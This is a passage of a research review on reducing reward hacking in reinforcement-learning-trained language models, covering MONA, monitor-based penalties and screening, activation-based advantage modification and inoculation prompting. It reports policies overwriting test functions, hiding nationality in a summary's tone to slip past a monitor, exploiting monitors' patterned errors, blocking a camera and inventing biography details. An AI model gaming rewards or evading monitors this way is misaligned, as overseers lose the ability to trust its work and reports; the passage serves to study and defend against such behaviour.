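Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action, and Farquhar and colleagues tested what goes wrong if it does. In their second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The developers wanted decisions that ignored nationality. They built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

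The policy from ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The policy trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the swap had almost no effect on its score.

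The researchers then replaced the approval with a measured outcome. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The hack returned under this seemingly reasonable reward. The policy learned to use a tone that influenced the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions.

An overseer who only predicts outcomes can make the same mistake. Filan pointed out that MONA is safe if the overseer doesn't foresee the high reward, or foresees it and knows it would come from a hack. The danger arises when the overseer correctly predicts a high reward but doesn't see how the policy will get it. Lindner thought this unlikely for a person thinking an action through, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might spot the hack and bet on the high reward.

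### Planning horizon and approval in Camera Dropbox

The programming and loan tasks have only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used *Camera Dropbox*, a grid, usually four squares by four, that contains two boxes and has a hole in one corner. The policy is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the policy first blocks the camera with one box, the episode continues after the other goes in, and the policy can then push in the first box too.

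The policy gets 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. Suppose it takes 6 moves to push in one box as intended, and 20 to block the camera and push in both. The researchers also define an intended reward, hidden from the policy, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second.

| | Measured reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| One box in 6 moves | 1 - 0.06 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
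| Camera blocked, two boxes in 20 moves | 2 - 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 - 1 - 0.20 = -0.20 |

An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the total penalty for moving is at most 0.5 points. The second box is always worth the extra moves, so a policy that plans far enough ahead will always prefer the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon, which is how many moves ahead the training took into account. A horizon of one move is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning. They calculated the approval from how well a policy that behaves as intended would do from each position, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

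With exact approval, the policy needed a horizon of only one move to learn the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made hacking more likely. The policy needed a longer horizon to do the task well when approval was noisier, but even at high noise the researchers found a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking.

They also tried giving no approval. The policy then needed a longer horizon to learn the task, because if the horizon doesn't reach the hole, the reward doesn't favour any move over another. It still avoided hacking better than a policy with very noisy approval, possibly because large random errors sometimes favour positions that lead to the hack.

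The horizon at which hacking appears also depends on how complex the hack is. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the policy needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, and hacking appeared only at longer horizons when it needed more boxes. A developer could use this to choose a horizon only if they knew how complicated the simplest hack was, and they would have to guess if nobody had discovered that hack.

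MONA also removed a hack that a policy had already learned. The policy started out hacking in every episode, and MONA brought it back to pushing one box in about as many training steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. The published curve shows the best of three runs, though all three were similar. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't just keep a policy from discovering the hack.

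### Learned approval in the 2026 reproduction

The exact approval in Camera Dropbox comes from a policy that already does the task perfectly, which a real developer wouldn't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026), an independent researcher's paper that isn't peer-reviewed, tested approval from learned models instead. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first classifier's probability minus the second's.

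| Training | Hacked | Pushed one box as intended | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. They confirm the published comparison but are not an independent repeat of those training runs. The 88% in the last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two figures.

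The policy with learned approval never hacked, but it rarely did the task either. It looks as good as the policy with exact approval if measured by hacking rate, but its intended-behaviour rate was only about 4 points above that of the ordinary policy, which hacked almost all the time.

Heath attributes the low score mainly to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original policies, and most configurations had only one seed. Longer training might produce a competent policy or one that hacks. Heath also acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the policy anything, in which case the absence of hacking is only weak evidence about MONA's effect. The comparison in the table can't show whether MONA prevented the hack, because ordinary training lasted about 650 times as long and might not have discovered the hack in 1,536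 steps either.

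## Do penalties and filters on detected hacks raise real performance?

Penalties and filters usually raise a policy's real performance compared with letting it hack. Most of the gain comes from preventing losses that hacking would have caused, and there is little good evidence that a penalised policy ends up better than one trained without the loophole. Unlike MONA, these methods act only on what a monitor flags, so their effect depends heavily on how good the monitor is.

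### How a flag changes the update

During training, the policy answers a problem and a monitor checks the answer for signs of a hack. A *penalty* subtracts points from the reward of a flagged answer. *Screening* drops the flagged answer, so it doesn't count towards the group's average and the update neither encourages nor discourages it. *Advantage modification* scores every answer by how much it resembles a hack and lowers the reward of those with above-average scores before the algorithm calculates advantages.

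In the coding task of Wong, Engels and Nanda, a program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. Suppose GRPO samples eight programs, all of which compile. Two solve the problem, one overwrites the test function, and five fail. The table shows each program's advantage if the monitor flags only the hack.

| Method | Honest solutions | Hack | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.3 | +1.3 | -0.8 |
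| Penalty of 3 points | +1.7 | -0.6 | -0.6 |
| Screening | +1.6 | (dropped) | -0.6 |

The penalty lowers the hack's reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as for a failed attempt. On a harder problem, with one hack and seven failures, all eight programs would earn 0.5, so every advantage would be zero. The policy would learn nothing from that problem, whereas without the penalty it would have learned to hack.

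### Training with perfect labels

In *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. They ran each method for 200 steps with three seeds. The prompt named the test function that the policy could overwrite. Without a safety method, the policy discovered the hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the final hacking rate was about 79%.

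The researchers had built the loophole, so they could label hacks perfectly. They ran each program against the real tests and called it a hack if it passed only its own version of the tests. With these labels, a 3-point penalty kept the final hacking rate at about 0%, and screening kept it at 0.9%.

Both methods also beat the clean baseline on the test problems with the loophole closed, and both differences were significant at the 1% level. The researchers show the sizes of these differences only in a chart. For comparison, the base model solved about 12% of the same problems.

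This lead surprised Wong, Engels and Nanda, who suggested two explanations. The clean baseline might have learned something similar to attempted hacking, such as writing its own test functions, even though this earned no reward. Or hacking might go along with poor reasoning in general, so that discouraging hacking improves reasoning. They said the question needed further investigation.

Neither explanation fits the penalty's reward arithmetic very well. A penalised hack earns 0.5, the same as a wrong program that compiles earns in the clean baseline. A correct program earns 3.5 in both cases, even if it contains an override. With perfect labels, the penalty therefore gives every compiling program the same reward as a sound scorer would, so it can't discourage anything that the sound scorer doesn't.

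The prompts differed, because only the version with the loophole named the test function. The three seeds may also have been lucky, which the significance test can't rule out because it treats the trained policies as fixed. Either explanation seems more likely to me than a real benefit from training with the loophole. Screening changes the rewards the policy learns from, so it could in principle have its own advantage, but the only evidence comes from the same three seeds.

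A workshop version of the study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), makes the more modest claim that the best methods performed about as well as clean training.

Penalties also preserved learning on the number puzzle in Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues applied a flat penalty to detected hacks while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most susceptible to hacking in their study. Hacking fell below 20%, and true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties worked better. These experiments also relied on the true reward or hack labels during training, so they too show only what is possible with an ideal monitor.

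### How monitor accuracy affected performance

To simulate worse monitors, Wong, Engels and Nanda randomly flipped 10% or 30% of the perfect labels. They also tried two realistic monitors, a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Runs with more accurate monitors tended to have higher final performance, with a correlation of 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. These correlations probably overstate the effect of accuracy, because monitor accuracy also fell by about 16 points on average in runs where hacking took hold. Hacking could therefore have lowered both accuracy and performance.

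At equal accuracy, performance was 2.3 points higher with screening than with penalties (95% interval: 0.3 to 4.3 points). But screening was worse at stopping hacks. Four screening runs ended with hacking rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run.

A detector's accuracy was a poor guide to whether a method would stop the hacking. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet no run hacked when the researchers used it to apply penalties. When they instead used perfect labels that they had degraded to 90% accuracy, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack.

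The judge was about 50% accurate during training even though it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, so most of its errors must have been false alarms. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection against hacking, but the policy hacked in two of the three runs that used the judge for screening. With both penalties and screening, policies trained with the judge learned much less than those trained with the probe or perfect labels.

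### Why false alarms cost performance

A short calculation shows how a monitor's mistakes change what pays. Let *s* be the share of problems the policy solves when it tries honestly, *r* the share of hacks the monitor catches, and *f* the share of honest answers it flags by mistake. With a 3-point penalty, the average rewards are

```
hacking:        0.5 + 3 - 3r
honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s - 3f

honest attempts earn more when  s > 1 - (r - f)
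```

Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected reward for a policy that solves 35% of its problems, the average when hacking starts, under a monitor that is right 90% of the time. Hacking earns 0.8 and honest attempts earn about 1.25. The other rows below extend the calculation to monitors that are equally accurate on hacks and honest answers.

| Monitor accuracy | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for honest attempts | Solve rate above which honesty pays |
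|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 100% |

Lowering the monitor's accuracy from 100% to 90% reduces honesty's advantage over hacking from 1.05 points to 0.45. Half of the drop comes from missed hacks and half from false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every hack but still be useless, because its detection rate *r* would equal its false-alarm rate *f*, so *r* - *f* would be zero.

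The average also obscures how rewards differ on hard problems. If the policy almost never solves a problem, honest attempts earn about 0.2 under the 90% monitor, while hacking earns 0.8. In 2025, Wong, Engels and Nanda saw something similar in the one run with a 90% monitor that learned to hack. About a tenth of the hacks escaped the penalty, which raised the average reward for hacking above the 0.5 that a failed attempt usually earned, so training reinforced the hacks.

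A 4-point penalty would have reduced the average reward for hacking to -0.1, below what even honest attempts with no chance of success earn (0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1). But it would also have increased the penalty for every correct program wrongly flagged as a hack.

The calculation describes the incentive once hacks are common, so it can't predict whether they will become common in a particular run. Under the 70% monitor, for example, the calculated incentive favours hacking, yet none of the three penalty runs with that monitor ended with a hacking rate above 20%. If a monitor cancels the reward for most of the first few hacks, the policy may not learn the hack within 200 steps.

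#### The cost to a policy that never hacks

False alarms interfere with learning even if the policy never hacks. Suppose two of eight programs are correct and the monitor wrongly flags one of them. That program's reward falls from 3.5 to 0.5 and its advantage from +1.7 to about -0.4, so the update makes a correct program less likely.

If the false alarms are random, they hit correct and wrong programs at the same rate, and correct programs still get higher advantages on average. But the noise they add increases the group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, so the difference shrinks. When a policy solves 25% of its problems, a correct program's advantage is about 2.3 higher than a wrong one's without false alarms. Random false alarms on 10% of answers reduce the difference to roughly 1.9, and on 30% to roughly 1.6.

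False alarms that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because they don't average out. If a monitor tends to flag correct programs written in a particular style, the policy learns to avoid that style. Wong, Engels and Nanda point out that GRPO gives one reward to the whole answer, so a penalty also discourages the legitimate parts of it.

When a correct program is flagged, screening discards it rather than penalizing it, but on hard problems the policy may have only one or two correct programs to learn from. In one of the 2025 screening runs, the monitor removed more than half of all answers. Correct answers were already rare, so the few hacks the monitor missed had a large influence on each update, and the policy learned to hack.

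### Longer runs with ten seeds

For their 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues trained the same model for 400 steps instead of 200, with ten seeds per method, and tested it on 238 problems instead of 113. They again included monitors with perfect labels but don't claim that any policy trained with those monitors beat the clean baseline. The 2025 lead should therefore count as an unconfirmed result from three seeds.

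Screening with perfect labels did much worse than it had in 2025. Hacking developed in four of the ten runs, even though the monitor had removed every hack from the updates. If each run has a 40% chance of developing hacking, three runs will all avoid it about 22% of the time (0.6³), so the earlier success could easily have been luck. The longer training may also have given hacking more time to develop.

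The explanation is that a program counts as a hack only if it is wrong. A correct program that also overwrites the test function therefore stays in the update, and training keeps reinforcing the overwriting. A penalty also reinforces it in correct programs but discourages it in wrong ones, which screening does not do. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend combining screening with a monitor sensitive enough to catch many of the attempts as well.

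#### Ordinary monitors and stronger judges

Wong and colleagues then used two monitors that had no access to the true labels. One was a judge, Qwen3 235B, instructed with a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The other was a probe trained on unrelated data to detect deception. Most runs still learned to hack. Real performance ended slightly above the base model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe, both far below the clean baseline.

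Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than monitors whose mistakes follow a pattern, even when they were no more accurate, because policies can learn the pattern and get past the monitor.

Policies trained with more capable judges tended to solve more test problems, but the judges' initial accuracy does not explain the difference. On a set of answers collected before these runs, GLM 5.1 was 85.2% accurate and Qwen3 235B 85.7%, and each caught about 67% of the hacks. Yet policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

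Wong and colleagues report that half the base model's solve rate is about 6%, which implies a full rate of about 12%. The model trained with the weaker judge therefore ended roughly where it started, while the one trained with the stronger judge gained about 7 points. They tested only four judges and say more are needed to confirm the pattern. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

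#### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

The size of the penalty mattered too. Penalties at half the usual weight, or from a monitor that rarely flagged anything, didn't reduce hacking. Doubling the weight and making the penalty proportional to the monitor's suspicion score suppressed hacking better, but 40% of these runs collapsed. In a typical collapse, nearly all the flagged answers were false alarms, and the policy ended up submitting short programs that didn't attempt the problem.

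Wong and colleagues count collapsed runs as failures, even though their hacking rates are near zero.

#### Easier training problems

Easier problems reduced hacking without any change to the monitor. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of equal size, of which the base model solved 20%, 38% and 49%, and tested every policy on the same hard problems. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hardest set learned to hack, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easiest set. The results hardly changed when they continued the easy runs to 800 steps, so those runs hadn't simply needed more time to learn to hack.

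One likely reason is that GRPO gives a hack a smaller advantage when more of the group is correct. The first hack in a typical group has an advantage of about +2 if the policy solves 20% of its problems honestly, and about +1 if it solves 49%.

Even among runs that learned to hack, performance was about 4 points higher after training on the easiest set than after training on the hardest. Wong and colleagues think easier problems partly protect what the model knows. The model may also have learned more from problems it could solve, whether or not it hacked on others.

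### Medical advice and biographies

Stopping a hack doesn't necessarily improve performance, and it didn't in the medical task. In that task, a patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. The policy earns 1 point for an answer that agrees with a physician's and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient, so always agreeing with the patient would earn 0.75 on average. The base model got about 25% of the training questions right, so it would earn far less by answering independently.

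Wong and colleagues improved the basic monitors by making them more sensitive and adding easier questions to the training set. They also replaced the judge with a more capable one, and used the probe to screen answers instead of penalising them. The improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points and the improved probe by 22.4, both to about the level of the clean baseline. Compared with the unmitigated run, performance on questions without a suggested diagnosis was unchanged with the judge and 1.2 points lower with the probe.

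The policies stopped deferring to patients' wrong guesses but became no better at answering medical questions, possibly because a correct answer always earned more than the hack, so training rewarded even the unmitigated policy for learning medicine. In the coding task, by contrast, a hack earned as much as a correct program.

For biographies, where the policy hacks by inventing details, the scores for the separate parts are more informative than the total.

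| Policy | Detail | Accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Clean baseline | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Unmitigated run | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge was the most successful method in this task. It reduced the hacking rate by 86 points and nearly tripled accuracy, recovering a little over half of the accuracy lost to hacking relative to the clean baseline. Yet the total score, the official measure of performance, fell from 1.46 in the unmitigated run to 1.25 because it still rewards invented details. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points and did not improve accuracy.

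Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the training task. The improved judge in the medical task looks like an exception, since it reduced hacking to the clean level with no measured loss in performance. The conclusion still seems right across the three tasks, since no single method worked in all of them.

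### Weakening the training signal for suspicious answers

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested advantage modification on a similar task. Wu and Tang gave small models write access to the function that tests their LeetCode solutions, without prompting them to use it. They acknowledge that removing this access would be simpler than any training method that counters the hacking, but they use the set-up to study hacking under controlled conditions.

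#### Three phases of training

Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with about 4 and 3 billion parameters, went through the same three phases in all five seeds:

- For about the first 10 steps, the policies often rewrote the test function, but mostly failed because their own programs couldn't pass the tests they wrote.
- From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
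- After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the function, this time with versions that only printed results and so couldn't fail. Hacking then took over.

Wu and Tang suspected that the policies returned to hacking because honest work earned too little. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to hacking. Wu and Tang then limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. Hacking took over sooner in both models when the limit was lower. This experiment gives more direct evidence than the one with easier problems, because it varies the reward for honest work without changing the tasks.

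#### How advantage modification works

Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether the speaker was taking an illegitimate shortcut. None were about programming. They took the difference in the model's internal activations between the two sentences, averaged it over 60 of the pairs, and called the result the *shortcut direction*. It correctly distinguished the sentences in all 20 remaining pairs.

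During training, they measured how strongly the activations for each answer pointed in this direction. They converted the measurements to *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. Answers with a positive *z* then had their reward reduced in one of two ways:

```
additive:        new reward = reward - αz
multiplicative:  new reward = reward × (1 - ασ(z))
```

The constant α sets the strength, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as *z* increases from zero. The reduction happens before GRPO calculates the advantages, so it affects the group's average. Finding the direction itself requires no labelled hacks, unlike training a probe on examples of hacking.

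At Wu and Tang's chosen strength of α = 2, the multiplicative version, which they describe as a discount, can make a positive reward negative. A hack with a reward of 3.5 and a *z* of 1 would keep 0.94 points at α = 1, more than the 0.5 for a failed attempt, but at α = 2 its reward would be about -1.6. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between those two settings. By the same formula, an honest solution with a slightly above-average score would lose its whole reward at α = 2.

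Wu and Tang found almost no such loss when they applied the method with the loophole closed. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the LeetCode test problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

#### Results with the loophole closed

The table gives percentages for the multiplicative version. HumanEval and MBPP weren't part of the training.

| Model and training | Hacking rate | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
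|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, clean baseline | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, unmitigated | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 | 48.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, advantage modification | 24.9 | 12.0 | 65.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, clean baseline | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unmitigated | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, advantage modification | 15.1 | 5.1 | 47.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, unmitigated | 79.0 | 11.5 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
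| Qwen3-4B, advantage modification | 18.1 | 20.1 | 63.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, unmitigated | 75.2 | 14.0 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, advantage modification | 16.0 | 24.5 | 67.1 | 65.0 |

Wu and Tang measured the hacking rate with write access and the other three scores without it. Overwritten test functions therefore couldn't contribute to Qwen3-4B's rise from 11.5% to 20.1%, so the policy submitted more correct programs. If the policy had kept write access for those scores, a fall in hacking could have lowered the score even as the policy improved.

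However, the rise doesn't show that the policy gained ability, because the unmitigated policy may have kept attempting the hack after it stopped working. Wu and Tang also don't report scores for the base models, so it isn't clear whether training improved Qwen3-4B.

The Qwen3 models also have no clean baseline. In the other two models, advantage modification recovered about 77% of the LeetCode performance lost to hacking for Phi-4-mini and 65% for Llama-3.2-3B. A penalty based on a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge recovered about half in each. None of these policies matched its clean baseline, and all of them still hacked in at least 15% of answers when hacking was possible.

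The LeetCode gains are better evidence than those on the other benchmarks. On HumanEval, the 4.8-point gain for Qwen3-4B amounts to about eight problems, too few for an unpaired comparison to detect reliably. On MBPP, the method raised Llama-3.2-3B by 6.6 points with the loophole closed, when there was no hacking to prevent. Wu and Tang attribute such differences to sampling, but this one is twice as large as any of the MBPP gains in the table. Still, all four models improved on both benchmarks, which would be unlikely if the method had no effect there.

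Wu and Tang chose α = 2 after comparing hacking rates and LeetCode scores for Phi-4-mini, so that model's results are probably somewhat inflated. They kept that value for Llama-3.2-3B, whose smaller recovery is likely the fairer estimate.

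## Do changes to prompts or training data stop hacking without lowering performance?

Changing the prompts or training data, while leaving the reward unchanged, can stop a policy from hacking, but several of these methods lower real performance. Removing hacked examples before reinforcement learning starts gives the best result, but someone has to be able to recognise them. The best-known change to prompts, *inoculation prompting*, almost eliminated hacking in one reinforcement learning experiment and failed in some runs of another, and real performance suffered in both.

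### How inoculation prompting works

The developer adds text requesting or permitting the hack to the training prompts, then removes it for evaluation and deployment. For `second_largest`, the developer might add that the code only has to work on the three listed tests. A hard-coded program then satisfies the prompt. The developer hopes the policy learns to hard-code only when it has permission, rather than as a general habit.

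Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed the idea with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once that sentence was removed, but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

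The capitals stand for the skill a developer wants to keep. GPT-4.1 learned them less well with the Spanish instruction than without it, but Qwen2.5-7B didn't have this problem. Inoculating against one habit can therefore weaken another that the model learns from the same examples.

#### Why the real task may go unlearned

If training only rewards hacks, making those hacks depend on permission doesn't teach the policy anything about the real task. Without permission, it may neither hack nor solve the problem.

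A rough formula from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, shows when this happens. It applies to any behaviour that we can measure as a rate, such as hacking or solving problems correctly:

```
rate after training = T0 + k(T* - Ts)
```

Before training, the rate is *T0* with the ordinary prompt and *Ts* with the inoculation prompt. Training pushes the rate towards *T\**. The constant *k* is the share of the change that remains when the inoculation prompt is removed.

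Suppose a model solves 20% of its problems and never hacks with the ordinary prompt, but solves 5% and hacks 90% with the inoculation prompt. Half of any change under the inoculation prompt carries over to the ordinary prompt, so *k* is 0.5. If all the training answers are hacks, the hacking rate with the ordinary prompt after training is 0 + 0.5 × (100 - 90) = 5%, and the rate of correct solutions is 20 + 0.5 × (0 - 5) = 17.5%.

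| Training answers | Training prompt | Hacking rate at test | Correct solutions at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | Ordinary | 100% | 0% |
| All hacks | Inoculation | 5% | 17.5% |
| Half hacks, half correct | Ordinary | 50% | 50% |
| Half hacks, half correct | Inoculation | 0% | 42.5% |

In the second row, inoculation prevents nearly all the hacking, but the model is slightly worse at the task than before training. In the last row it does learn the task, though less well than with the ordinary prompt, because only part of what it learned carries over. (The formula gives a negative hacking rate there, which I have read as zero.)

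Wichers and colleagues present the formula as a sketch, and *k* probably differs between behaviours. They tested it on GPT-4.1 mini with two pairs of traits. When the training replies were playful and brief, asking for brevity during training stopped the model from learning to be brief but kept almost all the playfulness. When the replies were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning either trait, because playful replies tend to be empathetic anyway.

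In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training answers, so a prompt that makes it hack more also leaves fewer honest solutions to reinforce. If every answer in a GRPO group is a successful hack, the policy learns nothing from that problem. An inoculation prompt that elicits the hack very reliably could therefore stop most of the learning.

### Results from fine-tuning on hacked answers

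Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a base model without instruction training, on short Python problems from MBPP. Each prompt showed one test, and each training answer just returned the value that test expected. They scored new answers on the visible test and two hidden ones. An answer counted as correct if it passed all three, and as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. This definition also counts unintentional bugs as hacks.

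Training with an inoculation prompt lowered the hacking rate and raised the rate of correct solutions, compared with the same training without the prompt. These are averages over at least five seeds. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems than before training, although every training answer was a hack.

Qwen2-7B can't have learned to solve problems from training answers that were all incorrect. Wichers and colleagues think it learned to follow instructions and write valid code, which an untuned base model does poorly. Mixtral Instruct fits this explanation, since it already followed instructions and its rate of correct solutions rose only slightly from its starting point. When half of the training answers were correct, all the inoculation prompts raised Qwen2-7B's rate of correct solutions above its starting point.

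Unrelated instructions, such as not to write any C#, worked much worse than inoculation prompts, so the benefit doesn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing. Inoculation also worked better than training on ordinary prompts and then asking for a general solution at test time.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an inoculation prompt by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that elicits the most hacking. For Mixtral, the correlation between how much hacking a prompt elicited and how well it worked was 0.57. The advice didn't help with Qwen2-7B, because none of the prompts made the untrained model hack. Those prompts still protected better than the instruction about C#, so something besides the amount of hacking a prompt elicits must matter too.

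Inoculation can depend heavily on the prompt's exact wording. On a task where the model learned to agree with users about arithmetic, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the prompt far less effective. Most of the prompts that worked on this task also slightly lowered accuracy. In preliminary experiments, inoculation protected less well when training went on for longer. But adding the inoculation prompt to clean data caused no significant loss of performance on the tasks, which matters to a developer who doesn't know whether the data contains hacks.

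Tan and colleagues also trained models on a dataset of reward hacks, but their aim was to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. Their inoculation prompt called the model a "malicious, evil assistant". General misbehaviour fell sharply, but the models still hacked without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice and didn't mention hacking.

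It is unclear how well those models could program. Wichers and colleagues point out that Tan's team didn't measure the effect on learning new capabilities. The models also got a score for "solution quality", but the published instructions for the model that judged it are about security vulnerabilities. This looks like a copying mistake, and it leaves the score's meaning uncertain.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

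Both fine-tuning papers left reinforcement learning to future work. Khalifa and colleagues used it to train models on the number puzzle in Countdown-Code, and included a note in the training prompts that the policy could override the checking function. Removing the note almost eliminated hacking in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

Real performance held up less well. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered. Penalizing detected hacks and removing hacked examples beforehand each preserved the true reward better. Even so, the policy could still do the task.

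The partial recovery is a little surprising, since a policy that hacks nearly all its training problems has few correct solutions to learn from. The policy may have hacked at first with or without the note, and only later learned to tell the two situations apart. In that case, it would be regaining ability it already had. This is a guess, and comparing the base model's scores with the fine-tuned model's on the same problems would help test it.

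#### Prohibiting the hack

Khalifa and colleagues also tried the opposite approach of forbidding the hack in the prompt. A mild version told the policy not to modify the test file or the checking function, and a stricter one warned that any trick would invalidate the solution. Both reduced hacking to below 20%, and faster than penalties did.

The true reward settled near 40% with the mild version and dropped to zero with the strict version, where the policy did not solve the puzzle and may have been unable to.

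#### Large differences between LeetCode runs

*Steering RL Training* tested inoculation on the LeetCode task with the overwritable test function. One prompt told the policy that its only objective was to pass the tests. Another presented the task as a check for weaknesses in a training dataset and invited the policy to exploit any it found. Wong, Engels and Nanda also tried adding an exact description of the loophole.

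Hacking in the training curves means that a penalty has failed, but with inoculation the policy is supposed to hack in training and stop afterwards. In one run with the "pass the tests" prompt, the policy never learned to hack, so its low hacking rate at test time would be little evidence of whether inoculation works.

The other runs ranged from hacking rarely without the prompt to having learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt combined "pass the tests" with the description of the loophole, and it also lowered performance the most on problems with the loophole closed. This is consistent with the explanation that eliciting more hacks leaves fewer honest solutions to reinforce, but three runs per prompt are only weak evidence for it.

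Describing the loophole in the prompt is also of limited use, because a developer who can describe it exactly can usually close it. Vaguer prompts could cover loopholes that nobody has found, but the ones tested here gave less protection.

#### Using one prompt to sample and another to train

As a possible remedy in reinforcement learning, Wichers and colleagues propose sampling answers with the ordinary prompt and adding the inoculation text only when updating the policy. The policy then isn't encouraged to hack while it writes its answers, so more answers should be honest attempts. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) use a related method called *recontextualisation*, which varies the prompts between sampling and training. Tan and colleagues report that it can reduce this kind of gaming.

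The design deals with only half of the problem in the formula. Correct solutions are more common in the training data, but the policy learns them alongside text that permits hacking, so they must still carry over to the ordinary prompt.

#### Wider misalignment is a different outcome

Anthropic used inoculation in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), which studied whether a model that learns to hack in Anthropic's own production training environments also becomes misaligned in other ways. According to *Steering RL Training*, inoculation reduced this broader misalignment, but the study did not examine how much hacking the model had learned or whether inoculation lowered performance at test time. The study is therefore not evidence either way about real performance.

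Even for misalignment, removing the training prompt may not prevent the bad behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and found that the model could still behave badly under other, harmless system prompts. Hacking might return in the same way, so an evaluation of an inoculated policy should use several ordinary prompts, including some that resemble the training text.

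### Telling the policy how reliable its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a label describing the evaluator to each training prompt. At test time, the label describes a better evaluator than any the model was trained with. The method is meant to teach the model how its behaviour should change as the evaluator improves, whereas inoculation is meant to separate the hack from ordinary behaviour.

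In the reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The flawed reward depended on *s*, the evaluator's suggestibility, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training.

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | 1, or *s* if that is larger | *s* |
| Model disagrees | 0 | 1 |

If the values of *s* are spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it. A model that can't see *s* therefore gains nothing by checking the sum. A model given an accurate label can earn more by rejecting wrong answers when *s* is below 1 and agreeing with them when *s* is above 1.

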